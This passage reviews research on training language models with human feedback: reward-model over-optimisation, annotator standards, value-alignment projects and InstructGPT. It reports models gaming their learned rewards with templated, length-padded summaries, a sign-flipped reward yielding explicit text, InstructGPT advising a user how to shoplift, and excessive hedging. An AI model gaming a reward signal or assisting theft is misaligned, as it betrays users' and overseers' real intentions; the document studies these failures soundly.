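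To separate the two effects, they fitted a statistical model that predicted which summary an annotator would choose using only which system wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted result for two summaries of equal length. At equal length, the feedback models' lead over the human-written summaries was about 5 percentage points smaller, and the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for around a third of the larger model's advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

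The reward model favoured longer summaries more strongly than the people whose judgments it was trained on. The researchers asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often other annotators preferred the edited version and how often the reward model scored it higher. Both rates were nearly 90% for edits that made the summary longer. For edits that made it shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only about two-thirds of the time.

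Some of the preference for longer summaries reflects a choice about what a summary is for, rather than bias. A reader in a hurry and a reader who will never see the original want different lengths. The researchers had the second reader in mind and judged a summary by how well it conveyed the post to someone who could not read it, a standard that favours coverage. The correction for length shows how the models would compare if length made no difference, but it does not establish how long a good summary should be.

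### Optimising too hard

A reward model that agrees with annotators about as often as they agree with each other can still be a bad thing to maximise. The researchers trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. Annotators then compared the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation raised the annotators' approval, but further optimisation lowered it while the predicted approval kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

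The over-optimised model wrote strange summaries that followed a template. For a post by a man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent also had someone "stubbornly" doing something, a string of question marks, some swearing and a plea of "pls halp". The summaries are long and contain the gist of each post, which suggests that the reward model gave high scores for length and coverage. The over-optimised model had drifted much further from its starting point than the two final models had. The average log ratio in its penalty was about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for theirs.

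ROUGE did worse on a similar test. Without training anything, the researchers had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. Human approval peaked with fewer summaries when they chose by ROUGE than when they chose by the reward model, and the peak was much lower. Learned rewards were therefore an improvement on ROUGE, but they had a milder form of the same weakness.

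Measuring this with people is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model whose verdicts counted as the truth, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. If $K$ is the average log ratio and $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows a simple curve, where $a$ and $b$ depend on things like the size of the proxy and the amount of data:

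$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The curve rises to a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. With made-up values of $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the peak is at $d \approx 7.4$, or $K \approx 55$, and the gain is back to zero by $K \approx 400$. The study also found that the drift penalty, which can limit how far a model moves from its starting point, did not measurably raise the gold score at any given distance.

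Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers cannot be the whole explanation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls over-optimisation an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. It also notes that the 2022 work did not find a formula for how the amount of preference data affects over-optimisation. A developer would need one to work out how much further a model can safely be optimised for each extra thousand comparisons.

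### Where values came in

Both papers give long-term safety as a motive, although the projects appear to be about capability and nobody asked the annotators of summaries about ethics. Ziegler and colleagues considered their work important for both capability and safety. In its public account, OpenAI put safety first and described conversation between machines and people as key to learning about human values. It gave "don't lie" as an example of a rule that learned rewards could bring into training. Stiennon and colleagues reasoned that a summariser's invented facts are easy to spot and do little harm, but that more powerful systems will make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. On this view, an inaccurate summary is both a poor product and a minor case of a system failing to do what people want.

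The 2020 paper defines its task as writing summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", so "what people want" here meant what the researchers judged to be good. They hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, the annotators were extending the designers' judgment, so it was reasonable to train them towards the researchers' answers. The researchers thought that deciding what makes a good summary was "fairly straightforward". But where people disagree about how a model should behave, they thought researchers' own labels would probably be the wrong standard, and that members of the affected groups should help define good behaviour.

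Even for summaries, the researchers made some decisions about acceptable text before any annotator saw a post. They filtered out posts on topics such as graphic sex and suicide, and reference summaries with too much profanity. They still warned that the models could write offensive or biased summaries, because Reddit posts often contain such material. None of the six qualities on the annotators' list counts against such material, and two of them, essence and style, could favour it, because a faithful summary of an offensive post may well be offensive too.

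A programming error in the 2019 project exposed a norm of this kind. Besides summarising, the model had to continue passages from novels in a "positive and happy" way, a task for which 5,000 comparisons were enough. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the reward model scored lowest. Reversing the full reward would normally produce gibberish, because it also rewards drift away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, apparently back to normal, and the model kept writing fluent English. It learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, rather than gloomy ones, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

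This happened because the researchers' instructions, after asking for the happiest continuation, told annotators to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not choose it "even if it expresses a positive attitude". Annotators picked only the best of four continuations and did not rate the others, but the reward model learned to score this text very low because they never chose it. The "sentiment" score therefore measured both cheerfulness and propriety, and propriety mattered more at the bottom of the scale. The instructions for the companion task, which asked for vivid physical description, had no such rule, so a cheerful sex scene could count as a bad answer in the first task and a good one in the second.

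## Five projects with broad social goals, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI's researchers could list six qualities of a good summary and compare annotators' choices with their own, but other researchers began with goals that are much harder to define. In their review of feedback research, Kirk and colleagues call several of these vague: less "non-normative" text, less "immoral" text, more "pro-social" text, more "legitimate" text, and a "positive impact on society". Each phrase comes from a different project, and each team had to replace it with something a person or a program could score. The replacements ranged from a children's comic strip to ratings of Reddit summaries.

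### A comic strip as the standard

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) worried that models trained on internet text are "prone to generating non-normative text (i.e. in violation of social norms)". They defined behaviour as normative if it meets the standards that members of a group share, and behaviour that breaks those standards need not be immoral. Because this definition ties every norm to a group, the researchers had to choose one.

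Their choice was built into the classifier they used. Spencer Frazier and others had trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier labels a sentence 1 if it is normative and 0 if it is not.

Peng and colleagues had a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue sentences from stories, and they used the classifier's labels to penalise bad continuations. If $L$ is the average loss per word of a continuation and $C$ is its label, the total loss is:

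$$\text{loss} = L + \rho\,\beta\,(1 - C)\,L$$

Here $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ shrinks by 0.05 with each round of training. With made-up values of $\rho = 2$, $\beta = 0.95$ and $L = 3$, a normative sentence has a loss of 3 and a non-normative one has a loss of 8.7. Because the label is only 0 or 1, sentences describing a murder and a slammed door get the same penalty if their average losses are equal. This could easily happen, since the paper's examples of non-normative text include a character who slaps a door and locks it.

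The team tested the method on everyday five-sentence stories, science fiction plot summaries, and sentences from *Plotto*, a book of plots for writers. The comic-based classifier worked poorly on the everyday stories, so the team collected new labels and trained a separate classifier for those stories. Seventy annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then labelled continuations as normative or non-normative, counting neutral sentences as normative. At least three people labelled each sentence, and the team used the majority label.

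| Share of non-normative continuations | According to annotators | According to the classifier | Sentences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 58% before, 23% after | 64% before, 26% after | 50 |
| *Plotto* | 73% before, 53% after | 81% before, 59% after | 50 |
| Science fiction | 27% before, 18% after | 35% before, 16% after | 300 |

By the annotators' count, non-normative text fell by between 27% and 61% of its starting level. Two of the three tests were small, and the 20-point fall for *Plotto* has a margin of error of about 19 points. On science fiction, the classifier's count fell by 55% and the annotators' count by only 31%. This looks like a mild case of the problem OpenAI had with its summaries, where a model improved more on the learned score than in human ratings.

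The experiment measured norm-breaking in single sentences of fiction, largely by mainstream American standards. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can look harmless out of context and that the comic reflects one culture's ideals. Describing bad behaviour is also different from behaving badly. Most stories need someone to do something wrong, and a crime writer would have little use for a model that avoids crime. The researchers compare their method to "teaching a language model to censor itself". If developers pushed a model far enough towards avoiding norm-breaking, they would make it worse at writing stories.

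They also tested whether sentiment, which is easy to score, could stand in for normativity. When they labelled 600 sentences for both, the two labels conflicted 47% of the time. The training method worked with other classifiers. With one for toxicity, it reduced toxic continuations from 57% to 31% in a model they had first trained only on toxic comments. They noted that a trivial change to the formula would make training penalise normative text instead, much as OpenAI's programming error had rewarded the text its annotators liked least.

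### Morality from ready-made datasets

Ruibo Liu led two projects at Dartmouth College that used datasets in which other people had already marked good and bad behaviour. In *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues say that finding training methods that "guide LMs to generate prosocial text" is of the "utmost societal importance". They do not define "prosocial". In the next paragraph, the goal becomes text that people prefer in accordance with "some shared human values", such as morality and non-toxicity.

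The SENSEI method used three datasets, each representing one value. The morality dataset had 20,000 examples from *Moral Stories*, in which people act well or badly in everyday situations. In one, Miles needs help getting to the airport in a wheelchair, and his friend Amy either takes him or stays home to watch television. The dataset for deontology, the ethics of duty, had 25,356 statements with reasonable or unreasonable responses. For a parent taking the children to the zoo, checking the weather is reasonable but bringing food for the animals is not. The non-toxicity dataset had 10,000 passages that the automatic tool Perspective had scored.

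Amy's choice is a good example of prosocial behaviour in the ordinary sense. Checking the weather is closer to common sense, and text can be free of toxicity without helping anyone. The three datasets therefore cover part of the usual meaning of "prosocial" and some things outside it.

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good examples from bad. They used its output as the reward for training GPT-2, then used the same classifier to measure how well the training had worked. That test favours SENSEI, so the more useful evidence comes from 210 annotators in the United States, who rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a text was "aligned with the human value" of morality, deontology or non-toxicity. They spent only about 19 seconds on each question.

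| Method, tested on *Moral Stories* | Aligned, according to the classifier | Average alignment score from annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all examples | 55.8% | 4.77 |
| Ordinary training on good examples only | 60.4% | 5.22 |
| DialoGPT, which writes several replies and picks the best | 75.3% | 4.81 |
| SENSEI | 93.5% | 5.25 |

The classifier scored SENSEI 33 points higher than the simpler method of leaving out the bad examples, but annotators rated it only 0.03 of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Its lead over the simpler method in the annotators' ratings was 0.06 for deontology and 0.36 for non-toxicity. The researchers tested for statistical significance only against ordinary training on all the examples, and in that comparison annotators rated SENSEI clearly higher on all three values, by 0.34 to 0.48. Except on toxicity, the annotators' ratings gave almost no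 reason to prefer SENSEI to the simpler method, despite the large gap in the classifier's scores.

The second project, *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), began with the observation that people can "easily fix immoral language" by editing it. It reused *Moral Stories* and the deontology examples, and added 38,000 chatbot exchanges that annotators had judged against moral rules of thumb. For each pair of a bad and a good response to the same situation, an algorithm found the minimal series of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the bad response into the good one. GPT-2 learned to write out these edits, followed by the corrected response.

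A group of 297 annotators rated how much each edit had improved the original "in terms of alignment with human values", again from 1 to 7. The question did not define human values. Second Thoughts averaged 4.85, 5.48 and 5.57 on the three datasets. InstructGPT, a larger OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, averaged 4.20, 3.92 and 3.06. The comparison somewhat favours Second Thoughts, which had trained on thousands of examples from the same datasets, while InstructGPT was given only a prompt. The result shows that a small model can learn this task well, but it is weak evidence that the small model has better moral judgement in general.

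After learning to edit, Liu and colleagues' model often gave moral but generic responses that had little to do with the situation. They therefore added a final stage of reinforcement learning to make responses more coherent. In the more successful version, the reward came from a classifier trained to recognise whether a response fitted its context, using good responses to other situations as the bad examples. Although this reward did not favour better morals, the average rating for alignment with human values rose from 3.80 to 4.85 on *Moral Stories* and from 3.86 to 5.57 on deontology.

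This has at least two possible explanations. A reply that ignores the situation may be a worse moral response, in which case being moral requires some capability. Or the annotators' general impression of the text may have affected their answers about values. The ratings are consistent with both explanations, and in either case, improving the model's ability to stay on topic raised its score for values.

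The researchers also asked annotators about their politics. On a seven-step scale from Democrat to Republican, each step towards Republican predicted a score 0.16 lower for the best version of the method. The predicted gap between the two ends of the scale is therefore 0.96 points, more than the model's 0.65-point lead over InstructGPT on *Moral Stories*. This does not overturn the ranking, since Republicans may have scored every method lower, and all the personal characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation. Liu and colleagues suggest that liberals may be more familiar with such tasks, or that conservatives may be more sceptical of aligning models with human values. The two groups may also have disagreed about which edits were moral improvements, in which case the average score combines two different sets of values.

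Moral theory had little to do with how the method worked. The paper links editing to utilitarian ethics, in which people choose the actions they think will do the most good for the most people. But the training doesn't estimate how much anyone benefits, and one of the three datasets comes from deontology, which is traditionally opposed to utilitarianism.

### Legitimacy as agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe a key challenge for the field as making text "helpful, legitimate, and aligned with human values". They do not define "legitimate" there, but they later explain that a statement of a group's shared view has to get its legitimacy from the group, whereas a summary can appeal to a source that people generally accept as true and unbiased. The DeepMind researchers therefore trained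 their model to write statements that the group's members would agree with.

The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and sorted them into 746 small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then wrote statements meant to express a consensus. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement and how well written it was, both on seven-point scales, but did not rate its legitimacy. The instructions described a high-quality statement as clear, coherent and able to justify its position.

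The reward model in this project did something that OpenAI's had not. It read one person's opinion along with a statement, and predicted how much that person would agree. The researchers could then combine the predictions for a whole group. If $u_1$ is the first person's predicted agreement, $u_2$ the second's, and so on for a group of $n$, the group's score $W$ is the number that satisfies:

$$W^{\,1-\alpha} = \frac{u_1^{\,1-\alpha} + u_2^{\,1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}$$

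When $\alpha$ is 0, the score is the ordinary average. Higher values give more weight to the least satisfied people, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit the score approaches that of the unhappiest member. (At exactly 1 the formula does not work, and the $n$th root of the product of the scores takes its place.)

In an invented example, four people's predicted agreement is 7, 7, 7 and 2 for one statement and 5, 5, 5 and 5 for another. The first statement has the higher average, 5.75 to 5. With $\alpha$ set to 2, the second scores higher, 5 to about 4.3. Choosing $\alpha$ means deciding how much weight to give a dissenter, which researchers can easily overlook when they take averages or majority votes. In practice, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to how people rated the statements, and the main results use the average.

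The trained model wrote 16 candidate statements for each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Groups preferred the result more than 70% of the time to statements from a suitably prompted Chinchilla without this training. Participants' favourite statement from the model also beat their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. The 65% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the other members had been writing their own views and were not looking for common ground. Questions that had split the group were a harder test, and in 41% of those rounds the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

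Bakker and colleagues also left some people's opinions out without telling them. Those people's agreement with the resulting statements was 0.47 points lower, but they rated the writing about the same. This result bears most directly on legitimacy, because it indicates that the model's statements depended to some extent on who had contributed and were not just bland enough to suit everyone.

Agreement is only part of legitimacy. People often accept the result of a fair vote that they lost, and they can agree with a statement while doubting that five strangers and a language model should settle the matter. The researchers did not ask participants about either attitude. They also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, probably including some on which legitimacy is hardest to achieve. And they discarded the ratings of about a third of participants,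 whose two ratings of the same statements differed too much. This is a sensible precaution against careless clicking, but it may also exclude people who were undecided.

### Society in the introduction

The fifth phrase comes from *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023). In the second sentence of their introduction, they say alignment with human values is essential "to ensure that these technologies have a positive impact on society". They add that human feedback can help identify problems with accuracy, fairness and bias.

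The rest of the paper describes a training method that uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, turned each comparison into a text containing a question, the worse answer labeled "Bad", and the better answer labeled "Good". The language model learned to produce the answers given these labels. Afterwards, a prompt containing the word "Good" led it to write the better kind of answer.

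The comparisons came from three existing datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, 19,578 comparisons of WebGPT's answers, and a collection of dialogues from Anthropic. The "human values" in this project were therefore the preferences of earlier annotators. Those who compared summaries had applied a standard that OpenAI's researchers wrote for their own purposes.

Liu and colleagues hired 75 annotators to compare their model's output with that of other models, including one trained by RLHF. The annotators could declare a tie.

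| What annotators compared | Chain of Hindsight preferred | RLHF preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 39% | 32% | 30% |
| Coherence of summaries | 48% | 32% | 21% |
| Coverage of summaries | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Helpfulness in dialogue | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| Harmlessness in dialogue | 40% | 21% | 39% |

These results, along with automatic tests such as ROUGE, measure the quality of summaries and dialogue. None of them measures fairness, bias or effects on society. The harmlessness ratings come closest, but annotators based them on text alone. Live conversations would have been expensive, so the researchers inserted their model's replies into existing ones, and the people in those conversations never responded to the replies.

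To find out whether a model was good for society, researchers would have to follow its users and the people they affected for some time. That is too much to ask of a paper about a training method, and the annotators' choices do support the claim that the method works. But the phrase about society describes why the researchers cared about the problem rather than what they achieved.

### The charge of emptiness

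Kirk and colleagues, in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, object to this kind of language and quote SENSEI's "shared human values" as an example. They take the idea of an empty signifier from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, and it fits these goals well. Most people would support a model that is "good for society", but whoever writes the instructions or supplies the labels for its training data decides what the phrase means. The finished model is still described as good for society, so one group's choices can be mistaken for everyone's.

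The charge applies more to the phrases than to how the researchers used them. Peng and colleagues defined their term and admitted that their standard was American. The SENSEI team did not claim that its findings would hold in all languages and cultures, and the Second Thoughts team published evidence that its ratings varied with politics. Bakker and colleagues explicitly rejected the assumption that everyone has the same preferences. Still, these qualifications are easy to lose, because "aligned with human values" fits in a title more easily than a description of the evidence, such as "rated higher by 297 people on Mechanical Turk."

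An invented example shows how much the missing definition can matter. Suppose developers want an assistant to have a positive impact on society, and a user asks it for a letter to the council objecting to a homeless shelter planned for their street. Reply A is the forceful letter the user wanted. Reply B is a milder letter, with a note on why the town needs the shelter. Ten annotators compare the two, and the developers could ask them the question in four ways, one for each cell of Kirk and colleagues' grid. The last column gives the lead in score that a reward model would learn from the made-up votes.

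| Cell | Question to annotators | Votes (A–B) | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, prescriptive | "Which reply is better for society? Count the effects on everyone, including people who would sleep in the shelter." | 2–8 | B leads by 1.4 |
| Broad, descriptive | "Which reply is better for society?" | 6–4 | A leads by 0.4 |
| Specific, prescriptive | "Which reply does more for public participation? Choose the one that puts the user's own view most clearly." | 9–1 | A leads by 2.2 |
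| Specific, descriptive | "Which reply is fairer?" | 4–6 | B leads by 0.4 |

The same ten people could cast all these votes without changing their views. Someone who thinks both that residents should be free to object and that the town needs a shelter might well choose A for participation and B for fairness. Training on the first set of votes would make the assistant more likely to argue with its users, while training on the third would make it more likely to write what they ask for. In both cases, the developers could truthfully say they had trained it to have a positive impact on society.

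The developers could not tell from agreement among annotators which question was right. The 9–1 vote is the most decisive, but mainly because the instructions leave annotators so little to decide. With the open question, the result depends on who answers. If the developers replaced two of the six people who chose A with two who preferred B, B would win 6–4. This is why Kirk and colleagues warn that an open question can conceal influence as well as share it. A small and unrepresentative group decides, although the question appears to let the public decide.

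### What a broad question can catch

Kirk and colleagues themselves give a good reply to part of this, which is that a broad question can catch "unknown unknowns". They recommend broad questions where researchers cannot reliably say which traits matter or check whether a model has them. If Reply B in the invented example contained a false statistic about shelters, an annotator asked the open question could vote against it for that reason, while one asked to judge only public participation would have to ignore the error. The developers would not learn about the statistic from the vote alone, but they could find out by asking for a short comment.

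Vagueness also matters less in extreme cases. If a third reply encouraged the user to burn the shelter down, nearly all annotators would reject it under any of the four questions. Some traits, such as length, hardly need a definition. Kirk and colleagues cite a Polish dictionary of 1745 that declined to define a horse because everyone can see what one is. But the meaning of "prosocial" is less obvious, and most requests an assistant gets don't involve anything as extreme as arson.

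The reply is a defence of broad questions, but four of the five projects did not ask one. Their annotators judged whether a sentence was normative, whether a text matched a named value, whether they agreed with a statement, or whether a summary was accurate. The researchers used broad language to describe their aims, where it could not help annotators notice anything. Only Second Thoughts asked people directly about "human values", and this open question revealed the link with party, which a narrower question might have hidden. But the researchers found the link only because they had also asked annotators which party they supported.

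## InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI later extended the method it had used for summarisation, where annotators judged one kind of text against one list of qualities, to whatever its customers typed. Its main model at the time, GPT-3, had learned only to continue text, so when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests of the same kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 to do what the user asked, and called them InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that these models had become the default for customers who built software on the company's service, and that this was the first time its alignment research had gone into a product.

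### Explicit and implicit intentions

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to act "in accordance with the user's intention". This included explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. For example, people who ask for a summary of an article expect the facts in it to be real, though they seldom say so. The researchers also described their aim as making models helpful, honest and harmless.

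Kirk and colleagues equate explicit intention with helpfulness, and implicit intention with honesty and harmlessness. This is nearly right, but helpfulness in InstructGPT also involved guessing users' unspoken wishes, such as what they meant by a badly phrased question.

The bigger difficulty is that some users do not have the implicit intentions. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and InstructGPT suggests switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Nothing suggests that this user wanted a harmless answer. The reply serves the user's intention, so it is badly aligned only if alignment also requires harmlessness. That requirement has to come from someone other than the user, which the phrase "user intention" obscures.

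### Helpful, truthful and harmless

Anthropic left its annotators to interpret such terms for themselves in the same year, but OpenAI wrote definitions. These come from the instructions for the final evaluation:

| Term | Meaning | Examples from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Follows the user's intention and helps with the task | Clear language; no rambling; not assuming that "football" means the American game |
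| Truthful | Gives accurate information and does not mislead | Adding no invented details to a summary; rejecting the premise of "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" |
| Harmless | Does not harm people, property, the environment or institutions that people need | Treating people with respect; no bad real-world advice; no sexual or violent content unless the user asks for it |

The categories overlap. The point about football is partly about fairness to people outside the United States, but it appears under helpfulness. Violent content counts as harmful only when the user did not request it, so that part of harmlessness depends on the user's instructions.

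The researchers replaced "honest" with "truthful" because honesty depends on whether a speaker believes what it says. They could check whether a model's statements were true, but they had no way to find out what it believed.

Harm was harder to measure. At first annotators marked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, an insult would do harm coming from a customer-service chatbot but might be useful for training a program to detect abuse. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained sexual content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

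### The change in priorities

Because a helpful answer can also be harmful, annotators needed an order of priority. They put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law.

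Ouyang and colleagues explained that the second order reflected "what we really care about". Training the model that way would have meant teaching it to refuse some requests, which involved design decisions they left for later. Applications carry different risks, so customers would probably need different settings, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. The order changed because refusal was hard to train, and the researchers' view of what mattered seems not to have changed.

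InstructGPT was therefore trained on one standard and tested on another. The stricter test is to the researchers' credit, but the difference can have mattered for only a few prompts. Annotators marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. For prompts like the paper's example of a story about a bear who befriends a seal, annotators would usually pick the same winner under either standard, so the overall preference scores mostly measure usefulness.

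### Choosing the annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about.

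The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, although the final choice was subjective. Someone who often disagreed with OpenAI's staff about what was offensive was therefore unlikely to get the job, even though OpenAI wanted annotators who could represent other groups' sensitivities. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

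The training data included sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. Annotators wrote most of the prompts in the first set, and customers supplied 80% of those in the second. For each ranking, an annotator ordered between four and nine outputs. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons, while choosing the better of two gives one. The 36 comparisons are not independent, since each output appears in eight of them, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together. They fixed this by training it on all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

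Annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had over Reddit summaries. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening tests and whose judgements it did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. The tests were evidently not needed for high agreement, though they may have had other benefits. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator judge most of the comparisons, so the training data contained few recorded disagreements.

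### Results by aim

The clearest gain was in usefulness. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and annotators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at every size. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Between the two largest models, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The second group of annotators preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not limited to the people who trained the model.

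Most of the test prompts were ones customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training.

The researchers also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. This is partly because such collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The usual capability argument for human feedback is that many useful tasks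 have no automatic measure, and the paper estimated how much of customers' work this was true of.

The results on truthfulness are good but uneven. A chart in OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-3 and InstructGPT with a model trained only on the annotators' sample answers:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Sample answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, where the answer should use only the text supplied | 41% | 8% | 17% |
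| Score on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT did about twice as well as GPT-3 overall, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (a rate of 21%, according to the paper).

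The model trained only on sample answers invented facts less than half as often as InstructGPT. Training on rankings made the model more popular with annotators, but apparently also made it invent facts more often. Since the rankings put helpfulness first, annotators may have rewarded fuller answers that contained some errors. The sample answers were also short, which left less room for invented facts.

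The researchers had also told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning due caution about what one knows. They suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much, which made it less useful. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and then listed the possibilities. It could also be too credulous. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

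For toxicity, the researchers had the models continue passages from the web, some of them already offensive. Perspective, the automatic tool that also scored SENSEI's non-toxicity data, rated the continuations. These are the average scores for the largest models, where a higher score is worse:

| Instruction before the passage | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
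| Use "maximally biased and offensive language" | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, more toxic when told to be offensive, and no different without an instruction. Human ratings showed the same pattern for the respectful instruction and for no instruction. I read this as evidence of obedience more than of better values. The announcement reported "small decreases in toxic output", and the scores in its chart match those for the respectful instruction. On customers' own prompts, sexual content, violent content and the denigration of protected groups were about equally rare for both models.

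Bias did not improve. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". If a model gives the first version a share $p$ of the probability and the second the rest, its score is the entropy:

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A model that gives both options equal probability ($p = 0.5$) scores 1, the maximum. One that gives "he" a probability of 0.8 scores 0.72. On the gender test, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and the largest InstructGPT 0.737. With the instruction to be respectful, GPT-3's score rose to 0.796, while InstructGPT's fell to 0.696, which counts as more biased. The measure is crude because a model that gave "she" a high probability for a mechanic would score as badly as one that gave "he" the same probability. The researchers thought InstructGPT had become more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotypical.

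### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning that aligning a model makes it worse at other tasks. They worried that a large loss would give people a reason to use unaligned models instead.

Their remedy was to keep training the model on some of GPT-3's original text during reinforcement learning. In the notation used earlier, $R(x, y)$ is the reward for an answer, including the drift penalty. The new objective adds a term for predicting ordinary text $z$:

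$$\text{objective} = \text{average of } R(x, y) \; + \; \gamma \times \text{average of } \log \pi_{\text{new}}(z)$$

The second term falls if the model gets worse at predicting the kind of text it first learned from, and $\gamma$, which the researchers set at 27.8, controls the term's weight. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

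| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback, no original text | Human feedback with original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that need reasoning about a passage, often with numbers | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the most sensible continuation | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The remedy recovered most of the lost performance on SQuAD and translation but very little on DROP, and it raised performance on HellaSwag above its level before the loss. With worked examples in the prompt, the gap on DROP shrank to about two points. Annotators liked the model about as much as they had before the remedy.

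Strengthening the drift penalty did not work as well. Even at 100 times its normal strength, some of the loss remained and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas the added text covers the much wider range of material GPT-3 learned from.

The remedy also had drawbacks. In an automatic version of TruthfulQA, the largest model gave true and informative answers 75% of the time without the original text and 69% with it. The researchers also warned that the added text could bring back bad behaviour common in it, and suggested filtering it for toxic content.

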